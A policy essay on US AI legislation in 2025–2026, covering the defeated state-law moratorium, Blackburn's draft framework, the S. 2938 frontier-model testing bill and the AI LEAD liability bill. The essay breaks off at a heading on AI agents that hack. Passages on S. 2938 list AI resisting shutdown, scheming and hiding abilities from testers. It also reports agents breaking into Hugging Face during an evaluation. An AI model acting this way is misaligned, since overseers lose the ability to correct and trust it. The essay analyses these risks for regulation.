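Hardly anyone spoke about catastrophe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, considers it the most important danger from AI, yet he could name only the podcaster Joe Rogan as having raised it aloud. His count is slightly too strict, because Greene also wrote, as Broadband Breakfast reported, that nobody could know what AI would be able to do within a decade and that it was risky to stop the states from acting. Safety groups nevertheless did much of the organising, mostly with people who had other worries.

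### China as an argument for the moratorium

The moratorium's supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI start-up, wrote that the provision would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the moratorium would let companies build technology for the military without interference. When Cruz conceded defeat, he told the Senate that China would be pleased with the outcome.

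Many opponents of the moratorium were as worried about China as its supporters were. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, accepted that competition from China was a risk but still thought the moratorium posed too great a danger to the ELVIS Act. The clearest example is Hawley, the author of S. 321, who believed that American technology companies were helping Beijing and so had little reason to think that freeing them from state law would weaken China.

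The China argument also applies much more to some state laws than to others. A ban on imitating a singer's voice does not slow a laboratory training a frontier model. Rules on how developers test their models or report accidents could slow that work a little, and a developer that sells one model nationwide would have to follow the strictest state's rules. So the argument is strongest against state laws on catastrophic risk, which had the fewest vocal defenders.

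### The five-year compromise

Blackburn had suggested a two-year pause, which Cruz dismissed. On Sunday 29 June they settled on five years. States could still enforce laws against child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, noted that Blackburn also hoped a deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz said Trump had called the agreement "terrific", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

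But the exemptions covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell objected that social media companies would call any attempt to protect children an undue burden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, where Chris MacKenzie works, warned that even the ELVIS Act might fail the test. Companies could have sued states over almost any of the laws that Blackburn thought she had saved.

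LawAI, a legal research group, reached a similar conclusion on Sunday night, and other groups sent its analysis to Senate leaders the next day. Bannon and Davis meanwhile called Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she withdrew from the deal, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

Bannon's side and the safety groups could both claim to have changed her mind, and the timing is consistent with both claims. The reason she gave matches the lawyers' analysis, which concerned the laws she cared about most. But the callers also warned her that prominent populists would treat the deal as a betrayal.

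### Why 99 votes overstate the agreement

Cantwell had already offered an amendment with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to delete the moratorium. She now offered it again with Blackburn, and Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins joined them. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to one, with Cruz voting to delete his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. According to Mowshowitz, he was opposing every amendment on principle.

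A few hours earlier the result had been in doubt. Even if all 47 senators outside the Republican party voted to delete the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Hawley, Paul and Johnson made three, so Blackburn's decision mattered a great deal, at least until Collins joined them. Cruz said afterwards that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which opposed the moratorium, also recalled that the outcome was uncertain until about one in the morning, when everyone realised "the votes weren't there".

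After that, a senator who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting for it, and doing so would have given future opponents an easy line of attack. The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson said that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Chilson on many things, believed him. The 99 votes against the moratorium therefore include its author and an unknown number of its supporters, so they are weak evidence of how many senators would vote for a federal AI law.

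Transformer called the result a victory more for groups hostile to technology companies than for AI safety, noting that Blackburn had accepted a moratorium when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists. It argued that the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium aimed only at laws like SB 1047, a California bill on extreme risks from the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Nobody can test that claim, but Blackburn's later proposals suggest it was reasonable.

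### The defence bill, the executive order and Utah

UnHerd (2025) reported that in November 2025 technology lobbyists and the Trump administration tried to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill. The opponents included Hawley, Paul, Bannon and Sanders, as well as Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Negotiators left the moratorium out. The coalition had blocked it again but still had no federal law that all its members wanted.

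Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to take states to court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws, according to AI CERTs. *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act aspires to unify U.S. tech strategy* described the stated policy as a "minimally burdensome" national approach that would keep the United States ahead of foreign adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress overturned them.

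The order did make it politically harder for Republicans to defend state AI laws. In July the White House had said that Trump was "fully supportive" of the budget bill without the moratorium. After December, Republicans who defended those laws were opposing a policy he had signed.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored HB 286, which would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety plan and reporting safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Any of these larger developers with a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

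Utah's HB 286, written by a conservative in a conservative state, covered both child safety and catastrophic risk. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A Utah House committee backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate despite its child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credited the White House with helping to stop it.

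The White House explained its position more fully on 20 March in a list of recommendations to Congress, which Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) sets out. It wanted states to keep their general child-protection laws but not to regulate AI development, which it called "inherently interstate" and important to foreign policy and national security. This was roughly the deal Transformer had guessed the Senate would accept, in which states could protect children but could not regulate the companies that build frontier models.

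Fiefia's bill did not stop him from beating a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, although there is no evidence that AI decided the race. That month he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in the Great American AI Act, a House draft. Another House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing many of the duties in HB 286.

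### Blackburn's offer to trade preemption for protections

Blackburn never opposed preemption in principle. In her July 2025 article she defended the states' right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", such as her Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital replicas, and a privacy law. That December she published an outline of what she wanted in exchange for preemption. On 18 March 2026 she released a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She was running for governor of Tennessee and had worked on the draft with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

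The draft offered something to most of the groups that had fought the moratorium. It would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm and repeal Section 230 after two years. It included the Kids Online Safety Act and Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots. Companies would have to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many workers they had replaced with AI. They could no longer claim that training AI on copyrighted work without permission was "fair use". Auditors would look for political bias against conservatives. Davis, who had fought the "AI amnesty", endorsed this federal rulebook in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a document from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. His endorsement suggests that he had objected to a moratorium with nothing in return.

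The draft also contains the testing programme of S. 2938. Title VI of *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, would set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not release a system until they complied, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its name, department and participation requirement match the text of S. 2938 on Congress.wiki, so Blackburn copied Hawley and Blumenthal's programme. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office listed the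 programme under "Protecting Communities", next to job losses and electricity bills.

Testing was already in the December outline, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, but other important parts changed in the three months between the two documents:

| Subject | December 2025 outline | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of advanced models | Mandatory | Mandatory |
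| Developers' plans for catastrophic risk, with reports to Homeland Security | Required | Dropped |
| State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Preempted | No express preemption |
| Advanced AI chips | American buyers come before China | Dropped |
| Section 230 | Narrowed | Repealed |

The December outline came closer than Hawley's own bills to serving all three motives in one document. Its chip provision resembled the GAIN AI Act and was far milder than the decoupling in S. 321. The outline also supports Transformer's reading of Blackburn, because she was willing to give up state laws, including those on catastrophic risk. But she would have replaced them with federal duties, so someone who feared catastrophe might reasonably have accepted the deal.

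By March, much less preemption was on offer. The general preemption clause in Blackburn's draft says only that the act does not preempt generally applicable laws, although her office promised "one federal rulebook" and AI CERTs described the draft as "asserting clear federal preemption". Some parts of the draft have their own preemption rules. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, would override conflicting state laws but let states protect minors more strictly. Nothing in Title VI displaces state laws on frontier models. Latham & Watkins judged the general clause more limited than the White House wanted.

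That makes it a bad deal for the tech right, which would get new liability, mandatory testing and stricter copyright rules, while many state laws would survive. In its March list, the White House also took the opposite position on several of these subjects, asking Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to leave the copyright question to the courts.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a disaster* agreed that the government needs the capacity to evaluate frontier models, but objected to the testing programme on practical grounds. The draft would also write into law the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops AI standards at the Commerce Department, and the Foundation thought it strange to build a second evaluation programme at the Energy Department within 90 days and with no new money. A sponsor could address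 much of this objection by choosing one agency and funding it.

Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Latham & Watkins reviewed it in late March. In June the House passed its own children's online safety bill, the KIDS Act, without the duty of care that she considered essential. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), she and Blumenthal called the House bill a "pale imitation" of accountability for Big Tech and promised to keep fighting for the stronger version.

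## The September 2025 bill for mandatory testing of frontier models

The testing programme in Blackburn's draft came from S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate deleted the moratorium. It is far shorter than Blackburn's draft and milder than the licensing plan the two senators had published in 2023. Developers of the largest models would have to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed to test those models, and could not release a model while they refused. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. Several news reports wrongly said that a model would also need the government's approval.

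### Which models and developers the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Utah's HB 286 later used the same figure. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which has to pass both chambers and go to the president like an ordinary bill.

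A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. "Substantially modifies" could cover a start-up that retrains another company's large open model. The department could ask the start-up for the original model's training data, which it probably never had, and the bill makes no exception for developers that cannot supply what is requested. A sensible Secretary wouldn't ask for the data, but the start-up would have to rely on the Secretary's judgment.

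S. 2938 does not exempt foreign developers. A Chinese laboratory that offered a large enough model to Americans would have to give the department the same material as OpenAI, though collecting a fine from it would be difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that serving legal papers on a company based in China is especially slow. Blackburn's draft would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive such papers, but S. 2938 would not.

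### Duties, tests and deadlines

A covered developer would have to participate in the department's new evaluation programme and provide "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", but only when the Secretary asked for them. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. A developer that broke either requirement could not deploy the model, meaning that it could not release it, sell it, publish its weights or give anyone access to it outside the developer's own custody.

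The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would offer "standardized and classified testing", so only people with security clearances could see the most sensitive parts. Red teams with skills comparable to those of real attackers would try to get past the model's safeguards to find its weaknesses. Independent assessors would also take part where feasible. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

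Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and would update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023 would thus be a recommendation for a later Congress to consider. If the programme took the full 90 days to start, the first plan would be based on at most 270 days of testing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

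The bill sets no start date for developers' duties, so they would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. A court would probably not punish a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, and the sponsors could easily fix the gap.

### No model has to pass a test

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a model the day after the department concluded from its tests that the model would help terrorists sabotage a power grid, as long as the developer had joined the programme and handed over everything the Secretary requested. The department could warn the developer and tell Congress, but the bill gives it no power to stop the release. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to wait for the tests to finish, because the bill sets no timetable for them.

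The first report, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), accurately said that developers would submit information and could not deploy a model until they complied. The bill contains no safety criteria for a model to meet and no approval for a developer to obtain, but later reports referred to them. Nextgov reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the fine would run for every day the model operated without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explained the condition correctly but then called it "pre-market approvals".

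The bill doesn't give the department a veto, but it's understandable that some people think it does, because a determined official might be able to use it that way for a while. This is partly because the bill never defines "participate", so a Secretary who wanted more power could argue that a developer participates only if it waits for the results. He could also keep asking for more material, since the bill sets no limit on the number of requests and gives developers no appeal. Dean Ball, a former technology adviser in the Trump administration, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported.

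The bill also omits much of what its supporters wanted elsewhere. It gives injured people no right to sue and has no rules on children's chatbots. It does not displace any state law. It defines an "adverse AI incident" but does not require companies to report one. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who thinks that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough" and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards.

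The ban on deployment also does not apply while a company uses a model only internally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of AI far more capable than humans, calls this a missed opportunity in its article *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The article favors requiring companies to disclose information before training begins and before they use a system themselves. The bill may allow more than the article suggests, since the duty to supply information on request is not limited to released models. The Secretary could probably demand a finished internal model and fine a company that refused. It is less clear whether he could demand one still in training, because the bill covers a system only once its training has passed 10²⁶ operations.

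This gap became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software-sharing site Hugging Face during one of the company's cyber evaluations. A ban on release would not have stopped the evaluation. Yet Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a September letter asking for a vote on S. 2938, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill might have helped indirectly, if earlier testing had alerted the department to what such agents could do.

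### Three motives in one definition

The department's tests would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition of that term reflects all three motives behind Hawley's programme. The last two columns of this table are interpretation, since the bill does not sort the incidents or specify tests for each.

| Kind of incident | Main motive | What testers could learn before release |
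|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing unintended goals | Fear of catastrophe | Whether the model does this in staged tasks |
| Scheming, such as hiding its abilities from its operators | Fear of catastrophe | Whether it deceives testers, though a good deceiver might escape notice |
| Weaponization by a foreign adversary, terrorists or another enemy | Hostility to China, fear of catastrophe | Whether it gives useful help with an attack |
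| Threats to critical infrastructure | Hostility to China, fear of catastrophe | Whether it can break into copies of real systems |
| "Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Hostility to Big Tech | Very little, since the effects depend on who uses the model and how |

Attempts to cause any of these incidents also count. The bill takes its definition of "foreign adversary" from federal regulations that list China as one, although the bill itself does not name China.

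The definitions are loose, as they were in S. 321. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when told to write one. Only the last item on the list, unpredictable behaviour, has to be "harmful to humanity". The clause on civil liberties, competition and labour markets is too narrow, because it joins them with "and". Read literally, it would not cover a model that destroyed millions of jobs but did not affect civil liberties.

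Careless definitions would do less harm in S. 2938 than in S. 321, where they could send someone to prison. They would mostly affect what the department studies, because a model's score has no legal consequence. This probably made it easier to put everyone's fears into one list, but the tests suit some of those fears much better than others. A red team can find out in a few weeks whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether it will lower wages in Missouri, which is a question for economists and may take years to answer. The department's plan would have to cover threats to competition and labour markets, and for those the department would need evidence beyond the tests.

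### The nationalization clause

If artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the programme would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization, which would mean taking an AI company or its technology into public ownership, is a surprising option to find in a conservative Republican's bill.

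Under the clause, the department would list options. Nothing in the bill allows it to nationalize AI, though Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* claimed that if the department thought a dangerous scenario likely enough, "it would be allowed to nationalize the technology". Congress would have to pass another law first, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, even though he said the Korean War required it.

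Reason also argued that fewer people would develop better AI if the government could take any company whose product was too good. The bill doesn't create that power, but the worry has some basis because investors might dislike even an official study of nationalization. The Foundation for American Innovation, another opponent, more accurately described the identical clause in Blackburn's draft as an instruction to study nationalization. MIRI welcomed the clause as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

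S. 2938 sets a lower bar for "superintelligence" than the term's usual meaning of an AI far beyond any human. The bill defines it as a system that can work on its own for long stretches, can "match or exceed" people across most tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system no better than a competent person at most tasks could meet the second condition. A department that took the definition literally might have to start work on its options well before anyone would say superintelligence had arrived.

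### What a 30-day violation would cost

The bill fines violators "not less than $1,000,000 per day" and sets no upper limit. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* described the same penalty in Blackburn's draft as "up to" $1 million, though that figure is the minimum.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. If it refuses to give the department the weights, releases the model anyway and complies 30 days later, it faces a fine of at least $30 million, or $1 million for each day.

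Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That figure extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, so it is only a rough guide to what the company earns. It works out to about $178 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would take in enough to cover the $30 million fine in about four hours, and the fine would be less than 0.6 percent of its revenue over the 30 days. The refusal and the release are separate violations, so a court might double the fine to $60 million, or about eight hours of revenue.

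Biometric Update called the fine "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies" and likely to stop them treating it as a business cost. This is wrong about the minimum fine for a company as large as Anthropic, because a month's lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than the $30 million in fines for that month. A higher fine would deter more, but the bill does not say how to calculate one, or whether the Secretary or a court would impose it. A big company might still obey to avoid a public fight with the government.

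The same fine could ruin a small company. A developer with revenue of $100 million a year takes in about $274,000 a day, and the minimum fine would be almost four times that. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to small developers and harder for large ones to ignore.

### The sponsors' case and their supporters

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that Congress needs to know what these systems can do before it decides how to regulate them, and that it can't rely on the companies to find out. The bill's stated purpose is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". This partly answers Kennedy's doubt in 2023 that senators knew enough to write a good AI law. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, Hawley said the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal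 accused the companies of having "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing.

Blumenthal also said the programme would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls, but the bill does not require the department to publish its findings. The test reports would go to the developers and the plan to Congress, and much of the testing would be classified.

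Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill the day it appeared. In a statement that MacKenzie published, its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about oversight. This argument makes it harder for developers to tell senators that AI needs no special attention while promising investors a machine smarter than people.

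MIRI's author called the bill "a big step in the right direction" but acknowledged that it would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence. He thought its main value would come later, by giving the government technical skill and making American proposals for an international agreement more credible. He also wanted the department's plan to explain how the United States could be sure other countries were managing the danger, a subject the bill leaves out.

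Other groups endorsed the same testing programme as part of Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by her office, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised her for seeing an "urgent need" to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI called her provisions on model evaluation a good start for bipartisan negotiations.

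Bannon's and Davis's support for testing is less certain. They endorsed Blackburn's earlier outline, which included mandatory testing, according to *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. But the outline also included much else that they wanted, and Davis's April 2026 statement praised the draft for protecting children, conservatives, communities and creators but did not mention the tests.

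### The objections

The most technical complaint is about the threshold. Computing power is a poor measure of danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Biometric Update pointed out that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 could be an example, if the company told the truth about its small budget. The threshold will also become less selective as chips improve and ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations.

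The case for the threshold is mainly practical. The bill needs a way to decide which models to test, and a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, while nobody knows how dangerous a model will be until someone has tested it. LawAI, commenting on a similar debate in California, called thresholds a "useful and necessary tool" even though they are imperfect. That argument is persuasive for choosing an initial group of models but less so over seven years, because every correction would need an act of Congress. The sponsors could let the Secretary add models below the threshold when there was evidence of danger.

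The security objection is harder to answer. Weights cost billions of dollars to produce and fit on a thumb drive, so the Foundation for American Innovation warned that giving copies to the government would create another place to steal them from. The Energy Department has a bad security record. Intruders got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence breached its business networks in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. This should worry China hawks, because a theft could give Beijing what S. 321 was meant to keep from it.

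The bill lets the Secretary request weights but doesn't require the department to hold every model's weights, and he could instead send testers to the company's own computers. The Foundation also conceded that companies' security sometimes fails. Still, the bill leaves the decision to collect weights entirely to the Secretary and sets no security standard for what he collects.

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a blog post on the bill, added that nothing would stop the department from sharing the material or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Release under the act is less of a danger than he suggested, since the act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information. Sharing is a real danger, but a clause limiting who may receive the material would be easy to add.

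Coyle also noticed that the bill provides no money. The department would start with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of secret work, and Congress usually provides money in separate spending bills. But S. 2938 doesn't even authorise an amount. The Great American AI Act, the House draft with the three-year freeze on state laws, would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to LawAI. Because developers would not have to wait for results, a poorly funded programme might not delay many releases, but it would produce weak evidence, and producing evidence is the programme's main purpose.

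The White House and its allies see losing time to China as the main danger. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which emphasised removing barriers to AI development. Reason argued that companies would spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of on staying ahead. Judging by the bill's text alone, the delay should be short, because a developer that already has the requested material can hand it over and go ahead. Testing might also help against China by showing which American models an adversary could turn into weapons.

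Many opponents worry more about where the programme would lead. Coyle called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. The New American, a hard-right magazine, made a similar complaint about Blackburn's version, arguing that the officials who tested AI could end up deciding who was allowed to operate it. Supporters don't really deny that the programme leads towards regulation. MIRI's author said one of the bill's benefits was a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". S. 2938 would pay officials to prepare the case for licensing, though it would not itself introduce it. Someone who opposes licensing in principle therefore has a good reason to vote no, however short the initial delay.

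The Foundation for American Innovation's objection to a second testing body also applies to S. 2938, since the Commerce Department's Center already tests models with the companies' consent. The Foundation thought the Center was the natural place for evaluations because it already works with both the developers and the national laboratories. It called voluntary testing a "healthy equilibrium" and did not want an "FDA for AI models". The comparison fails for S. 2938 and for Blackburn's copy of its programme because, unlike them, the FDA, which approves medicines, can keep a drug off the market when it fails its trials.

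The Foundation is right that building two programmes would be wasteful. Its defence of voluntary testing is weaker, because a company can withhold its most worrying model from a voluntary programme. By September 2026 the Trump administration had its own process for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment, but it had not disclosed the rules. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a letter demanding the rules, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Under a law with published duties, developers would at least know what was required of them. Congress could put the Commerce Department's Center in charge of those duties and still make testing mandatory.

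### Referral to Ted Cruz's committee

On the day Hawley introduced the bill, the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which handles science, technology and interstate commerce. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, whose moratorium Hawley had just helped to defeat, could kill the bill by not taking it up.

Hawley had wanted AI bills to go through the Judiciary Committee, and S. 321, which adds a chapter to the criminal code, did go there. S. 2938, which has no such link to criminal law, went to the Commerce Committee. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on that committee, so they could not vote on their bill or offer amendments to it there.

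Blackburn does sit on the committee, and she cosponsored S. 2938 in March 2026, the same week she released her draft. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but predicted that the industry would resist. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still showed no action since the referral. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members (15 Republicans and 13 Democrats) to have signed on. Even if Cruz had allowed a vote and every Democrat had joined her, the result would have been a 14–14 tie, which defeats a bill in committee, so the sponsors needed at least one more Republican.

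Cruz was open to some federal rules on AI. By September 2026 he was discussing a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators were also considering giving the government power to block unsafe models. That would go further than anything in S. 2938, although companies could challenge a block in federal court.

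But Cruz's version would also override some state laws on AI risk, a goal of his since the moratorium, and put the work in a department that his committee oversees. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. So both committee leaders had alternatives to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

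## Bills to make AI companies liable for harm

Hawley also backed two bills that would let people sue AI companies, which S. 2938 would not. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley as cosponsor on 29 September 2025, the same day Hawley introduced S. 2938. A year later Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with AI systems that hack into computers.

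Liability appeals to people who distrust Big Tech because it lets them blame a company for an injury without first deciding how dangerous AI will become. Hawley told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that he complained about executives who offered "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He wanted a simple rule for their companies: "if you break it, you pay for it".

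### AI as a product

American law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective cars, toys and medicines, but courts have been unsure whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle the question by making every AI system a product under federal law. An injured person could win against the developer on any of four grounds:

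- The developer took too little care in designing, training or testing the system. The plaintiff would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- The developer gave inadequate warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.
- The system did not live up to a specific claim the developer made about it.
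- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. This is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every possible care.

The bill leaves unclear whether a plaintiff who relies on strict liability must also show a better design. The rule requiring a better design uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", a strict liability term, but refers to the clause on careless design. The answer could decide many cases, because nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that never misbehaves.

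The bill's definitions are as loose as those in Hawley's other AI bills. An AI system is any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a satellite navigation app. The bill sets no threshold for computing power, and a hobbyist who publishes a free model is a developer. Harm includes death, injury, property damage, financial loss, reputational damage and emotional distress.

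Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue for compensation or for an order to stop the harm. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, that period would not start before they turned 18.

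The bill would stop companies from using their terms and conditions to take these rights away. Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that one of the biggest AI providers had rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under the bill, a court could refuse to enforce such a term if it unreasonably limited the provider's liability.

The bill would let states keep stronger laws, so it would not create the single set of national rules that the tech right wants. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit came afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warned that this could be unfair and violate due process. The objection has some merit, since a developer cannot go back and redesign an old model. Families are already suing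 without waiting for Congress to act. An NPR review of legal records found at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, according to KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), and Character.AI settled several of them in January 2026.

### Foreign developers

Before offering an AI system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. Otherwise, the US Attorney General could ask a court to keep its systems off the market. A Chinese developer could obey this rule and still ignore an American judgment, because the agent only accepts the papers and does not pay the damages.

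The bill therefore lets plaintiffs seek damages from the "deployer", meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, if a court cannot reach the developer or the developer is insolvent. For example, an American clinic that ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own computers could be liable for R1's defects as though it had built the model. The clinic could then try to recover the money from DeepSeek, but would probably fail.

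This would make Chinese models riskier to use, but it would not ban their import as S. 321 would. It would also discourage businesses from using models from any foreign company with few American assets, or from an American start-up that might go bankrupt.

### The bill on AI agents that hack

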